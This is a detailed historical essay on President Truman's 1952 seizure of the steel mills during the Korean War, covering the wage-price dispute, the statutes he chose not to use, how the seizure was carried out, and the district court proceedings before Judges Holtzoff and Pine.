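# Truman's 1952 steel mill seizure and the Youngstown ruling

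## The steel dispute and the laws Truman could have used

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry to stop a strike due to begin just after midnight. The government took legal possession of the mills, but the companies' own managers went on running them. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to take the mills. He gave them back the same day. The case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), is named after one of the steel companies and Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, whom Truman had put in charge of the mills.

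Truman acted by executive order, a written directive from the president to the executive branch. He named no statute authorising the seizure, and his lawyers defended it as inherent power, meaning authority a president claims from the office itself, without a statute or a specific clause of the Constitution. The companies asked a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A court can suspend an injunction during an appeal by granting a stay. Anyone who disobeys a court order commits contempt and can be fined or jailed.

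### Wages and prices in the Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the United States sent troops without declaring war. By April 1952 there were more than 100,000 American casualties, according to Joshua Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Rearmament and panic buying drove prices up at home. In September 1950 Congress passed the Defense Production Act, and Title IV let the president control wages and prices.

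Truman did use the price half of that power, though some accounts say he rejected general price controls and relied on a wage board to hold down inflation. In *Radio and Television Report to the American People*, Truman (1951) was already arguing that June for extending the inflation controls. On the night of the seizure, he told the country in a broadcast published by the Truman Library (1952) that the government had been limiting wages and prices for more than a year under laws Congress had passed. The steel companies also spent months asking officials for permission to charge more, which they would not have needed without price controls.

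Separate agencies handled wages and prices, as Truman explained in a statement of 22 December 1951 (Truman Library, 1951). The Wage Stabilization Board, with members from labor, management and the public, would recommend what raise the steelworkers should get. Only then would the Office of Price Stabilization decide whether the raise justified higher steel prices. The separation was meant to keep raises from automatically leading to price increases, which would have given employers little reason to resist raises and set off new wage demands. Under the rules as officials applied them, a company with large profits had to pay for a raise out of those profits.

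The steel companies had to agree on wages before they knew what prices they could charge, and they wanted the price settled first. Truman replied that the law would give them any price increase they were entitled to, and that they needed no other assurance in advance.

### The bargaining

The United Steelworkers had gone without a raise since December 1950, while workers in the car, rubber, electrical and meatpacking industries had won 13 to 17 cents an hour. The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire on 31 December 1951. In November the union asked for 35 cents an hour, by Korman's account, and many other changes. According to the federal mediators, the leading companies made no counterproposal on economic issues and said that any raise would need an equivalent rise in steel prices. On 22 December Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board and asked both sides to keep producing.

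The union's lawyers later filed a friend-of-the-court brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case, with the Supreme Court. According to *Brief for the United Steelworkers of America, CIO as Amicus Curiae* (Goldberg, Harris and colleagues, 1952), the union might have done better by refusing to delay its strike, because a court could then have delayed it by 80 days at most, after which the union could have pressed all its original demands with no board recommending a compromise. The union agreed to wait anyway. On 27 December it postponed the strike to 3 January, and a convention of 2,500 delegates then postponed it to 24 February. When the Board needed more time, the union moved the date to 23 March, and then to 8 April. The delays totaled 99 days.

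The Board reported on 20 March, over the dissent of its industry members. It recommended a raise of 12.5 cents an hour, increasing to 15 cents after about six months and 17.5 cents in January 1953, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022). Truman told the country that the raise averaged 13¼ cents over 1952, but this schedule works out to 13¾ cents. The Board also recommended holidays, Sunday pay and other benefits, and estimates of the whole package ran from 18 to 30 cents an hour, according to EBSCO's reference article on the case. It also recommended the union shop, which requires every worker to join the union.

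The union accepted the Board's package, but the companies refused it unless they could charge about $12 more for a ton of steel. The two sides then argued in public about how much profit the companies made on each ton. Truman put the profit at $19.50 a ton and the cost of the whole package at $4 or $5 a ton. He also said the companies could immediately raise prices by close to $3 a ton under the Capehart amendment of 1951, which gave firms a right to recover certain earlier cost increases. By his figures, the companies could absorb the entire package and still make $17 or $18 a ton, compared with about $11 in the three years before the Korean War.

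The $19.50 was profit before tax. Truman had not mentioned that in the broadcast, but he confirmed it in a letter of 27 April, also at the Truman Library (1952). His reason was that price ceilings based on profits after tax would have to go up with every tax increase, defeating their purpose. The companies said in a newspaper advertisement, the Torrance Herald's *Why Talks in the Steel Wage Dispute are Stalled* (1952), that the demands would add more than $1 billion a year to their costs. Truman's totals imply an output of roughly 128 million tons, so $1 billion is nearly $8 a ton, well above his estimate and well below $12.

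In private, the government and the steel companies were much closer on price. On 3 April the companies made their first economic offer to the union since November, a package worth 14.4 cents an hour, if they got the full Capehart increase. The union turned it down. The same day Ellis Arnall, the director of price stabilization, secretly offered the companies a price increase of $4.50 a ton, but they held out for at least $5.50. The talks collapsed on 4 April with the two sides perhaps a dollar a ton apart, and the union called its strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

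This was formally a labor dispute, but the main disagreement was between the companies and the government. The union's lawyers, who had an interest in saying so, quoted Arnall's testimony to Congress that the wage talks broke down because his office would not agree to a price increase that covered the labor cost. Howard Westwood's account is better evidence because he was one of the companies' own lawyers. In *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case*, a review of Maeva Marcus's 1977 history, he called Truman's statistics "less than candid" but agreed that the main obstacle was the size of the price increase the government would allow.

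Truman could have ended the crisis by granting the steel companies the price increase they wanted. He refused because the price office had already turned down the paper, brass, truck and auto parts industries, and he did not see how it could keep refusing them once steel had won an exception. He also refused to let the mills close. He said steel was going straight from the plants into defense production, and the country had no stockpile of the kinds it needed.

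### The three statutes

Congress had passed three laws that bore on the situation, and Truman's advisers found a reason to reject each one.

The obvious choice was the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over Truman's veto. If an actual or threatened strike across an industry would endanger national health or safety, the president could appoint a board of inquiry to report on the facts. He could then have the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction blocking the strike for up to 80 days. After that, the union could walk out, and the president had to report to Congress.

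Truman gave two reasons for not using the Taft-Hartley Act. The board of inquiry would need a week or two, during which the mills would be shut, and the union had already voluntarily delayed its strike for 99 days, longer than any judge could have ordered. Korman writes that Truman and his staff never seriously considered the act. Truman's dislike of a law he had vetoed may have played a part, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because he had used the act against a copper strike after that union refused to stop for the Wage Stabilization Board.

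Truman could have named a board of inquiry well before the last night before the deadline, which weakens his first reason for not using the Taft-Hartley Act. The act covered threatened strikes as well as actual ones, and the April deadline had been public since late March. A lawyer for Bethlehem Steel suggested the even quicker step of appointing the Wage Stabilization Board itself, since it had just spent three months on the facts. Goldberg and colleagues called the idea stultifying. Their better argument was that if unions that waited voluntarily then got an injunction as well, no union would volunteer again, and the government would lose the one procedure that had been settling defense disputes without compulsion.

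Truman's second reason is harder to rebut, and it shows that he blamed the companies. An injunction would have kept the men at work on their 1950 wages and required nothing of the companies. If the government seized the mills, it might raise wages itself. Korman reports that Truman hoped this threat would push the companies to settle, and that the union preferred seizure to an injunction for the same reason.

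Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the president to seize plants. He could order materials that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed, and he had to tell the producer that the order came under the act. If the producer "refuses or fails" to fill the order in the time he set, the president could take immediate possession of the plant. Justice Department lawyers saw two difficulties. The section did not mention strikes, and the government usually bought tanks and shells from manufacturers, who bought the steel, instead of buying steel from the mills itself. Defense officials argued against using the procedure because they thought it was slow.

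Justice Tom Clark, who had been Truman's Attorney General, answered these objections in his Youngstown opinion. He wrote that the government could have ordered steel directly and had the mills ship it to the makers of planes and tanks, and that an order did not have to cover a plant's whole output before the president could seize the plant. To show how quickly a seizure could follow an order, he cited the Federal Enameling and Stamping Company of McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, which the government served with a compulsory order on 13 September 1918 and seized the same day. He also noted that Section 18 covered producers who failed to fill an order, while the seizure laws of 1916 and 1940 had covered only those who refused one. The broader wording helps with the strike problem, since a mill whose workers have walked out has failed to deliver even if its owners refused nothing. Clark added that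 the government had never explained, in its briefs or in argument, why it could not have used Section 18 in time.

The last route was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which covered the taking of property for national defense. Under Section 201, the president could requisition equipment and supplies, taking them by administrative order and paying afterwards. To take land and plants, the government had to bring a condemnation suit, file a declaration of taking, and deposit its estimate of fair compensation before a judge would make the owners give up possession. Doing this for most of the country's steel mills in the few days after the talks failed would have taken a great deal of paperwork and money. The U.S. government's *Brief for Petitioner* called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

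The Defense Production Act, as Congress first wrote it in 1950, let the president requisition plants in the same way as supplies, leaving the owners to sue for payment later. The Justice Department itself proposed requiring condemnation suits for plants instead, for convenience and to follow the usual practice with real estate, and Congress made the change in the summer of 1951. Until less than a year before the steel strike, Title II had given the president something close to the power that Truman wanted.

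### What Congress left out in 1947

None of these laws gave the president a general power to seize plants to stop a strike. The War Labor Disputes Act had allowed such seizures during the Second World War, but that power ended with the formal close of hostilities on 31 December 1946, just after a winter of telephone and coal strikes. Congress therefore had recent seizures in mind when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, and it decided against giving the president a general seizure power. A House member proposed an amendment that would have let the president seize any industry facing a shutdown when public health and security required it. After debate, the House rejected the amendment by more than three to one.

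Robert Taft told the Senate that the labor committee he chaired had also left out seizure because, if the remedy were always available, whichever side expected to do better under it would stop bargaining and wait for the government. He had considered drafting a seizure bill but did not want to enact one before an actual emergency, and he thought the 80 days would give Congress time to write a law for the particular case. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who reviewed this record in 1952, found that Congress had provided for seizures at least 16 times since 1916, each time limiting when or for how long the president could use the power. He read the 1947 decision as a conscious choice to withhold that power.

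Goldberg and colleagues pointed out that in 1951 the House had debated and defeated a bill to take labor disputes away from the Wage Stabilization Board, so Congress did not regard Taft-Hartley as the only way to handle a defense strike. The vote supports Truman's decision to go to the Board in December. It gives much less support to the seizure in April, because neither the Board's procedure nor Taft-Hartley included a power to take the plants.

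Truman could still have asked Congress for a law covering steel alone, as Taft had intended, but he thought it would act too slowly. The next morning he told Congress in a message (Truman Library, 1952) that he would gladly work with it on legislation but did not believe it needed to act immediately. His advisers had urged him to rely on his own authority as chief executive and commander in chief, and he needed little persuading. By Korman's account, he assured his staff that a president could act "to keep the country from going to hell."

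## How the government took over the mills

Truman signed Executive Order 10340 on 8 April. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952), the printed file of the case, contains the order and the telegrams and sworn statements that followed. Sawyer took over the mills by telegram, without the soldiers that governments had used in some earlier seizures. The mills kept running because the people who received the telegrams and their workers stayed on the job.

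### Executive Order 10340

Truman began the seizure order by citing the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, the war in Korea, the failure to settle the labor dispute, and the need for steel for weapons, the atomic program and the civilian economy. He claimed authority under "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and as president and commander in chief.

Truman's order seizing the steel mills did not cite a specific statute, as his orders usually did. When he seized the railroads in August 1950, he cited a 1916 act of Congress, and when he appointed a board of inquiry into a coal dispute that February, he cited the Taft-Hartley Act. Lawyers for E. J. Lavino and Company, a Philadelphia firm on the seizure list, called the omission close to an admission that his advisers had found no statute to cite. Their filing is printed in the same record as US Steel's *Chronology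 of Labor Dispute*.

Truman then gave his instructions in seven clauses:

1. Sawyer takes possession of whichever of the listed companies' plants he thinks the national defense requires, and runs them or arranges for others to run them.
2. He may work through any public or private body or person he chooses, and all federal agencies must cooperate with him.
3. He sets the terms of employment. Workers keep their right to organize and bargain collectively, provided that their activities do not interfere with the running of the plants.
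4. The companies' managers carry on as before, collecting and spending money in the companies' names, unless Sawyer decides otherwise.
5. The companies keep their existing rights and debts. They may go on paying dividends and interest, again unless Sawyer decides otherwise.
6. Sawyer returns a plant when he judges that the national defense no longer requires him to hold it and he has reason to expect that it will run effectively afterwards.
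7. He may issue regulations and delegate his powers.

The fourth and fifth clauses of Truman's order made the seizure easier for the companies to accept, since managers kept their jobs and shareholders kept their dividends. The threat to the companies was the third clause, which let Sawyer raise wages with their money. Truman set no penalty for managers who refused to manage or workers who stayed home. The third clause did not protect strikes, but it did not forbid them either.

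### The telegram and Order No. 1

Sawyer telegraphed the president of each company that he was taking possession of its mills from midnight Eastern Standard Time, one minute before the strike deadline. He excluded coal mines, metal mines and the railroads whose workers came under a separate labor law. He appointed each president Operating Manager for the United States, telling him he was "called upon as a loyal and patriotic citizen to serve". Each president was to wire back: "I acknowledge receipt of appointment as Operating Manager on behalf of the United States".

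The wording asked only for an acknowledgment of receipt. A president who thought the seizure illegal could send that sentence without conceding anything.

The operating managers were also instructed to fly the American flag, post a notice that the government had taken possession, tell their employees, and go on making and selling steel as before. They were to keep separate books for the period of government operation, which would matter if anyone later had to work out what the government and the companies owed each other. A manager who thought some of his plants had nothing to do with the dispute could recommend that Sawyer return them.

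Order No. 1 followed by mail. In it Sawyer defined the property he was taking broadly, to include franchises, rights and funds, and declared that all the companies' managers, officers and employees were "serving the Government of the United States". The companies' presidents would serve as operating managers under his supervision "until further notice". He forbade anyone to interfere with the operation of the plants or the sale of their products.

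He did all this in a hurry. The telegram was addressed to "President, —— Steel Company", with a blank for the name, and the notice for the factory gates had a space for the company to fill in. US Steel, the largest producer, received its telegram on 9 April, when the government had held its mills since midnight. The number of companies varies between sources. Truman's list has 85 names, Sawyer's list of operating managers has 71, and a photograph caption, the Truman Library's *Charles Sawyer signs orders directing the 74 steel companies* (1952), gives 74. Subsidiaries account for much of the difference between the lists. Bethlehem Steel and its offshoots take up six places on Truman's list and one on Sawyer's.

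### The people Sawyer needed

To keep the mills running, Sawyer needed the company presidents, their managers and staff, the steelworkers, the rest of the federal government, and his own department.

The presidents objected but went on running their companies. Benjamin Fairless, the president of US Steel, wired back, "Although under protest I shall act in that capacity". He added that his lawyers believed neither Sawyer nor Truman had authority to take the property, that neither he nor the company accepted the seizure, and that they would go to court. Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem were already in court on 9 April, and they all kept making steel while they sued. Youngstown's lawyers complained that the company's officers and employees faced criminal penalties if they resisted, and fear of that may have influenced some of them. The companies also had little to gain from refusing. Sawyer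 had not yet changed wages, a judge could rule within weeks, and a company president who shut down a mill in wartime would have taken the blame that Truman was trying to put on the industry.

The managers below them kept doing the same work as the week before. Walter Watson, a vice president of Youngstown, swore that steelmaking was highly technical and needed constant attention from experienced people, and that Sawyer's agents might do irreparable harm by giving orders about it. Watson was arguing against the seizure, but his point also explains why Sawyer had to leave the managers in place. The government's lawyers argued in court that the companies could hardly claim irreparable injury when their own managers were still in control.

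On 11 April Sawyer set up a small organization to help him run the industry, though the Commerce Department never tried to make steel itself. The organization had a comptroller to collect financial reports, a production division to read the operating managers' reports, a compliance division to check that the managers followed orders, a liaison officer to deal with them, and a solicitor. For everything else he relied on the department's existing staff.

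Truman had ordered every federal agency to cooperate, and most did so by supplying evidence. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, swore that military production used 13.5 percent of the country's carbon steel and 84 percent of its super-alloy steel. Ammunition used 35 percent of the output of one form of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition went to Korea. Henry Fowler, whose National Production Authority allocated scarce materials, estimated that a strike would cut supplies of iron and steel products by about 90 percent and, after eight weeks, paralyze production of nearly all weapons containing steel. He expected some ammunition and specialized parts to suffer at once, but admitted that he lacked complete figures on manufacturers' stocks and that many manufacturers could keep going for a time. His evidence supports damage building up over weeks better than a general collapse within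 days, which weakens the claim that the government had no time for slower procedures.

The Office of Price Stabilization could have done the most to end the dispute, but it did not change its position on prices. On 16 April Arnall repeated to a Senate committee that he would not let prices rise to cover the wage increase. Two days later Sawyer asked the companies and the union to hold one last joint meeting. Both agreed, but the companies first wanted to know what price they could charge if they settled. Sawyer could not get them an answer that day, so he postponed the meeting.

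The companies had begun cooling their furnaces in expectation of a strike, but the steelworkers stayed at work for three weeks after the seizure, hoping that Sawyer would raise their pay.

### The company that did not make steel

E. J. Lavino and Company made ferromanganese, an alloy used in steelmaking, and refractories, the heat-resistant materials that line furnaces, but it made no steel. Its president, Edwin Lavino, never received Sawyer's original telegram, but a copy reached him on 10 April. He replied the same day, acknowledging his appointment at the three plants whose workers belonged to the steelworkers' union, at Plymouth Meeting and Sheridan in Pennsylvania and Lynchburg in Virginia. He reported that the flag was flying and the notice was up. He also wrote that those plants had no labor dispute and that he was complying without giving up any legal rights.

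Sawyer replied on 12 April, releasing all the company's property except the three plants. On 14 April Lavino asked for those back as well, and asked Sawyer to end his appointment as operating manager. Four days later he had received no answer, and the company sued.

Lavino had a good case for release. Andrew Leith, a vice president of the company, explained in an *Affidavit* (1952) that Lavino always bargained with the steelworkers' union separately, after the steel companies had settled, and that talks for 1952 had not begun. On 4 April the president of the union local at Plymouth Meeting posted a notice saying that a steel strike would not involve Lavino's workers. Three days later the company received letters from Philip Murray, the union's national president, calling a strike at all three of its plants. Leith also objected that the Wage Stabilization Board's recommendations included a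 union shop, which Virginia law prohibited.

Sawyer answered in a sworn statement of 23 April that Truman had referred a dispute between Lavino and the union to the Wage Stabilization Board on 29 December, under the terms of his original referral a week earlier. Lavino insisted that it had not been a party to the dispute referred on 22 December. The two dates may explain the disagreement, because the Board's executive director confirmed that the White House had sent further lists of companies on 24 and 29 December. A company could have been on a list without having bargained.

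Sawyer kept the plants because, after consulting the company and the union, he believed the workers would strike if he returned them. By that reasoning, a union could keep any plant under seizure by threatening to strike. Lavino put up the flag as the government asked, then wrote letters objecting, and then hired lawyers. His plants kept running throughout.

### The strike of 29 April

On 29 April a federal judge ruled the seizure illegal, and the steelworkers walked out. When the government's lawyers asked the judge to suspend his injunction, they warned that Murray had publicly announced an immediate strike if the government lost possession of the mills.

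On 30 April the appeals court granted a stay, which gave Sawyer legal possession of the mills again. The executive order, the operating managers and the notices on the gates were the same as on 28 April, but the workers had left, and the stay did not bring them back.

Truman therefore asked the union and the companies to help get the mills operating. In *Telegrams to Industry Leaders and to the Union President Calling a Meeting* (1952), dated 1 May, he told Murray and the heads of six steel companies that the government was "now in a position to continue the operation of the steel mills". He appealed to Murray and his members, "as loyal Americans", to do everything they could to restore full production, and invited both sides to the White House on 3 May. Murray agreed on 2 May, and the men returned to work.

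Truman was careful to make requests in his telegrams to the six company heads. Four of them, Fairless of US Steel, Charles White of Republic, Arthur Homer of Bethlehem and Clarence Randall of Inland, were operating managers whom Sawyer had appointed and could instruct. But instructing them would have been useless, because they could not make steel without the workers.

When the seizure ended on 29 April, the steelworkers walked out, and Truman had no soldiers at the gates and no order of his own that could bring them back. The stoppage was short, and the men might have returned anyway once the government had the mills again, since they had preferred seizure from the start, but they would still have been working because the seizure suited them.

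### Neustadt's conditions

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, used the seizure as one of three main examples in *Presidential Power* (1960). The other two were Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 and Dwight Eisenhower's decision to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 to enforce school desegregation. Neustadt is best known for the thesis that "Presidential power is the power to persuade", as quoted in Wikisum's *Neustadt*, a set of graduate students' notes. The three cases look like exceptions because in each a president gave an order and someone carried it out.

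Neustadt called such orders self-executing and found five conditions they shared. The people who receive the order are sure the president himself gave it, understand exactly what he wants, have the means to do it, and believe he has the right to ask. The public also knows he gave it. When a condition is missing, the president has to go back to persuading. Even when all five hold, Neustadt thought, giving an order is usually a last resort after other methods have failed, and it can have serious drawbacks.

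Truman's order to seize the mills easily meets the first four conditions. He announced it himself on national radio and television, its meaning was clear, and Sawyer needed only a list of names and a telegraph office to carry it out. The fifth is harder to apply, because Fairless flatly denied that Truman had the right to seize the mills but ran them anyway. He seems to have found it easier to obey because a court could decide the question. Neustadt's fifth condition may therefore be too strict. People will sometimes carry out an order they consider illegal if they expect a judge to rule on it soon and can undo most of the damage afterwards.

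According to Neustadt, the White House wanted Sawyer to change wages quickly to keep up the pressure on the companies. Sawyer had little enthusiasm for the job and moved slowly, and the courts stepped in before he had changed any wages.

Sawyer's statements largely support this. On 12 April he said he would not consider wages until John Steelman, the acting director of defense mobilization, had finished mediating between the two sides. Steelman gave up on 15 April, and Sawyer promised to proceed "promptly but not precipitately". On 18 April, after talking to Truman and the Attorney General, he said he would start considering wages on 21 or 22 April. On 20 April he told a television audience there would certainly be some wage increases. On 25 April, when the judge was hearing the case, a government lawyer still described a raise as something that might happen.

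Sawyer had some excuses for not raising wages. Steelman's talks took up the first week, the price question blocked the joint meeting that Sawyer proposed, and several companies were asking a judge to stop him. But no court order prevented him from raising wages between 9 and 29 April, and he let the date he had set pass. Truman's order also left him room to delay, because its third clause gave him the power to set wages without naming an amount or a deadline. The order therefore did not meet Neustadt's second condition, a clear instruction.

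The steelworkers got no raise during the seizure, though some accounts say they did. Sawyer had not ordered one by 29 April, when the judge ruled against him. The stay gave him a second chance, and on 1 May the appeals court refused the companies' request to attach a condition to it, but he issued no wage order in the next two days. On 3 May the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and barred him from changing pay or conditions unless the companies and the union both consented. They never did, and he had changed neither when Truman gave the mills back on 2 June. The mistaken accounts probably come from Sawyer's broadcast promise or from the companies' court papers, which described increases he was "about to" impose.

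Those papers also show why the companies feared the wage power more than the seizure. John Stephens, US Steel's vice president for industrial relations, calculated that the Board's recommendations would cost his company $100.4 million in 1952 and $141 million in 1953. He put the eventual rise in labor costs at 29.8 cents an hour, well above the headline recommendation of 17.5 cents, because he included holidays, vacations, Sunday pay and the effect of higher wages on overtime and pensions. At 20 hours of labor for each ton of steel, that came to about $6 a ton. He then doubled it to $12, the increase the companies were demanding, arguing that the cost of the materials and services US Steel bought would rise about as fast as its wages, as it had in the past.

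Stephens also argued that a raise would be almost impossible to reverse. US Steel had not made a general wage cut in 15 years, and he expected that trying to take back an increase would cause lasting resentment or a strike. The companies would therefore still be paying it after Sawyer returned the mills, even if a court later found that he had no right to grant it. The union would also have its raise without giving up any of its other demands, and the companies could no longer offer the raise in exchange for dropping them.

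## The case in the lower courts

The companies' lawyers sought a court order before the seizure took effect. At about 11:30 p.m. on 8 April, within half an hour of the end of Truman's broadcast, John Wilson, a lawyer for Youngstown, was at the home of Walter Bastian, a federal judge in Washington. Wilson wanted a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction that a judge can grant before the two sides have prepared their cases. Bastian set a hearing for the next day, and the request went to Judge Alexander Holtzoff, a Truman appointee.

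### Suing Sawyer instead of Truman

Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem had sued Sawyer but not Truman. According to the transcript, when Holtzoff asked their lawyers about this, they disagreed on whether a judge could issue an injunction against a president. Bruce Bromley, for Bethlehem, thought a judge could but knew of no case in which one had. Wilson doubted it. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the Supreme Court had refused to stop President Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts, which put the defeated South under military government.

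They agreed that the question did not matter, because courts had often stopped officials who acted without legal authority. Wilson added that the decision was Sawyer's own. Truman had told him to take whichever plants he thought necessary, and Sawyer had declared in Order No. 1 that he deemed it necessary to take these.

Truman could hold the mills only through subordinates, and suing Sawyer instead of the president made a court order much easier to enforce. If Sawyer disobeyed an injunction, a judge could fine or jail him for contempt without deciding whether any court can punish a president. Bromley said the judge could also protect a particular plant with an order against the man Sawyer sent there.

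Holmes Baldridge, the Assistant Attorney General who argued for the government, told Holtzoff that money could repair any injury the companies had suffered. He said that in earlier seizures the government had made a wage contract with a union only once, with the coal miners in 1946, but he would not promise that Sawyer would leave wages unchanged. He also warned that a restraining order would in effect be an order to strike, since the union had called off its walkout only because of the seizure.

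Holtzoff refused the restraining order that afternoon without deciding whether the seizure was legal. He said an injunction against Sawyer would in substance nullify a presidential order, and that a court should not do indirectly what it could not do directly. He added that the wage increase the companies feared was still only a possibility, and that they could return to court if that changed. He also relied on Baldridge's concession that the companies could sue the government for damages whether or not the seizure was lawful. But he rejected the suggestion that an emergency creates power, and told Baldridge he would not adopt the view that anyone in the government had unlimited power.

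### Baldridge before Judge Pine

On 10 April the companies asked Bastian for an early trial. He withdrew because he owned 30 shares, worth about $1,000, in Sharon Steel, which was not a party to the case. Both sides were willing to let him stay. Bastian telephoned Judge David Pine, a former federal prosecutor appointed by Franklin Roosevelt, and Pine took the case within the hour.

Pine heard two days of argument on 24 and 25 April, and the transcript is in the record printed for the U.S. Supreme Court. US Steel asked only for an order forbidding Sawyer to change wages and working conditions, not for the return of its mills. Baldridge objected that the company wanted the seizure to protect it from a strike and the injunction to protect it from a raise. When Pine asked whether any other company took US Steel's position, nobody spoke up.

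Near the end of the first day, Pine asked Baldridge what power the government was relying on. Baldridge said it was relying on the first three sections of Article II of the Constitution, which deal with the presidency, and "whatever inherent, implied or residual powers may flow therefrom", not on any statute. Pine asked if that meant unlimited power in an emergency. Baldridge said the president could do whatever the emergency required, and Pine asked whether the power was then unlimited if the emergency was great enough.

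Judge David Pine asked Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge whether the president's power was unlimited if the emergency was great. "I suppose if you carry it to its logical conclusion, that is true," Baldridge said, but he named two limits: "One is the ballot box and the other is impeachment." He also agreed that the president alone decides whether there is an emergency and that no court can review the decision. The ballot box did little to limit Truman, who had announced in March that he would not run again.

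Pine had already tested the claim by asking whether any court could step in if the president told Sawyer to take Baldridge into custody and have him executed in the morning. Baldridge said he would have a remedy if a statute protected him, but could not think of one. Pine reminded him of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and gave him the night to think about it. Baldridge returned with *Ex parte Merryman*, an 1861 case in which the Chief Justice had ruled against Lincoln but could not make him comply. Pine then offered an easier example, the seizure of Baldridge's own house. Baldridge replied, "I would rather, Your Honor, not answer a case in that extremity."

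Baldridge argued from the text that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, while the president has all executive power, listed or not. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", but Article II vests the executive power in a president without that phrase. Pine restated this as a claim that the people, in adopting the Constitution, had limited Congress and the courts but "did not limit the powers of the Executive". Baldridge said, "That is the way we read Article II of the Constitution." Pine told him he had never seen that view in any authoritative opinion.

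The wording does differ, and lawyers had argued about the difference since the 1790s, but it is not enough to establish Baldridge's argument. Even a president who holds all the executive power has to show that taking over a private company without a statute is an executive act.

Baldridge tried to show from history that presidents had inherent power to seize property. Lincoln had seized railroads and telegraph lines, Woodrow Wilson had seized the Smith & Wesson arms factory, and Franklin Roosevelt had acted on inherent power at least a dozen times before Congress passed a seizure law in 1943. Judge Pine said that a man who steals your wallet does not create a precedent by getting away with it. He wanted a case in which a court had approved a seizure without a statute, and Baldridge could not give him one.

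Baldridge also argued that no court could enjoin the president, or Sawyer as the president's "alter ego". Even if Pine stopped Sawyer, he said, Truman could immediately appoint somebody else to operate the mills, or do it himself. Pine answered, "That bridge would be crossed when it is reached." The suggestion was less threatening than it sounds, because the companies could have sued any replacement on the same grounds, and Truman could not personally run an industry spread over dozens of companies. Still, either step would have meant that the president was deliberately evading a court order.

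The government also hurt itself on timing. Baldridge complained that he had received the companies' briefs minutes before the hearing and asked for a week to answer them. Pine was willing to wait if Sawyer would leave wages alone in the meantime. Baldridge could not promise that, so Pine said he would put aside all other work and decide as soon as he could. Officials were already preparing a raise. Baldridge read out a letter of 23 April in which Sawyer asked Roger Putnam, the economic stabilization administrator, to draft changes in pay "as quickly as practicable" for Truman's approval. Baldridge added that the government meant to allow the Capehart price increase at about the same time. The letter shows that Sawyer was acting on wages but, two weeks into the seizure, was still waiting for someone else to write the order.

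### Press, Congress and Truman

Most newspapers had attacked the seizure from the start as government by decree. Truman made things worse at a news conference that month, when a reporter asked whether the inherent powers that let him seize steel mills would also let him seize newspapers and radio stations. He answered that in similar circumstances a president "has to act for whatever is for the best of the country", as printed in Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He did not say that he wanted to seize a newspaper, but he did not deny that he had the power to.

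Congress was already holding hearings on the seizure, and the Senate was considering an amendment to a spending bill that would have barred using its funds to run the mills. Baldridge's performance embarrassed Truman's supporters in Congress, who distanced themselves from it and then let it be known that Truman disavowed it too. In the 27 April letter that explained his figures for steel profits, Truman acknowledged in general terms that the Constitution limited his powers even in an emergency.

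Truman's public position had been milder than his lawyer's. In a message the day after the seizure, he had told Congress that it could choose a different course, and Baldridge read part of that message to Pine. A power that Congress can overrule is much easier to defend than one limited only by elections and impeachment. When Lavino's lawyer remarked that the president could not manufacture a labor dispute where there was none, Pine replied that the Attorney General claimed unlimited powers for the president, and the courtroom laughed. Baldridge then tried to narrow his claim, saying that he was claiming only a power to seize in the circumstances of this case.

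### Pine's opinion

Pine ruled on 29 April. That day he received a supplementary memorandum from the government repeating the narrower claim. He wrote in a footnote that the memorandum applied the claim to this case without changing the general theory the government needed to win.

Pine first considered whether the seizure was legal. He held that the president has only the powers that the Constitution or a valid statute gives him, including those reasonably needed to use them, and found none that covered the seizure. He adopted a passage from a 1916 book by William Howard Taft, the former president who later became Chief Justice, denying that a president has any "undefined residuum of power" to use as he thinks best for the public. He rejected Theodore Roosevelt's opposite view, that a president may do whatever the nation needs unless the law forbids it. Each court decision that Baldridge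 had cited involved a statute, a state of war or a specific constitutional duty, or was a case in which nobody had raised the question of legality. Earlier seizures had gone unchallenged, but Pine did not see how repeating an illegal act could make it legal.

He quickly rejected the argument about the defendant, since Truman was not a party and the courts had enjoined executive officers many times. Among other cases, he cited *Williams v. Fanning* (1947), in which the Supreme Court had let a suit proceed against a local postmaster without the Postmaster General because an order to the postmaster alone would give full relief. An injunction ordering Sawyer to give up the mills likewise required nothing of Truman.

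Judges normally weigh the harms before they grant an injunction early in a case. Pine doubted that he had to, since he had firmly concluded that the seizure was illegal, but he did it anyway. The disaster that the government predicted would happen only if the union struck despite the damage to national defense, the Taft-Hartley Act, which nobody had tried in this dispute, failed, and Congress then failed to act. Pine was unwilling to assume all that.

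Judge David Pine wrote that a strike, "with all its awful results", would harm the public less than a "timorous judicial recognition" that there might be some basis for "unlimited and unrestrained Executive power".

Pine's weighing of the harms is the weakest part of his opinion. He had declined to assume, among other things, that the steelworkers would strike, but they walked out within minutes of the ruling, before he signed the injunction. The government's lawyers later complained that he had simply counted his view of the merits as a harm to the public. The complaint has some merit. Holtzoff had left the mills with the government three weeks earlier without recognizing any unlimited power, and Pine could have called the seizure illegal and still delayed his order until a higher court had ruled. His comparison also depended on how much power the government was claiming. If Baldridge had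 claimed only the power to hold the mills until Congress decided otherwise, a steel strike in wartime would have been much harder to dismiss.

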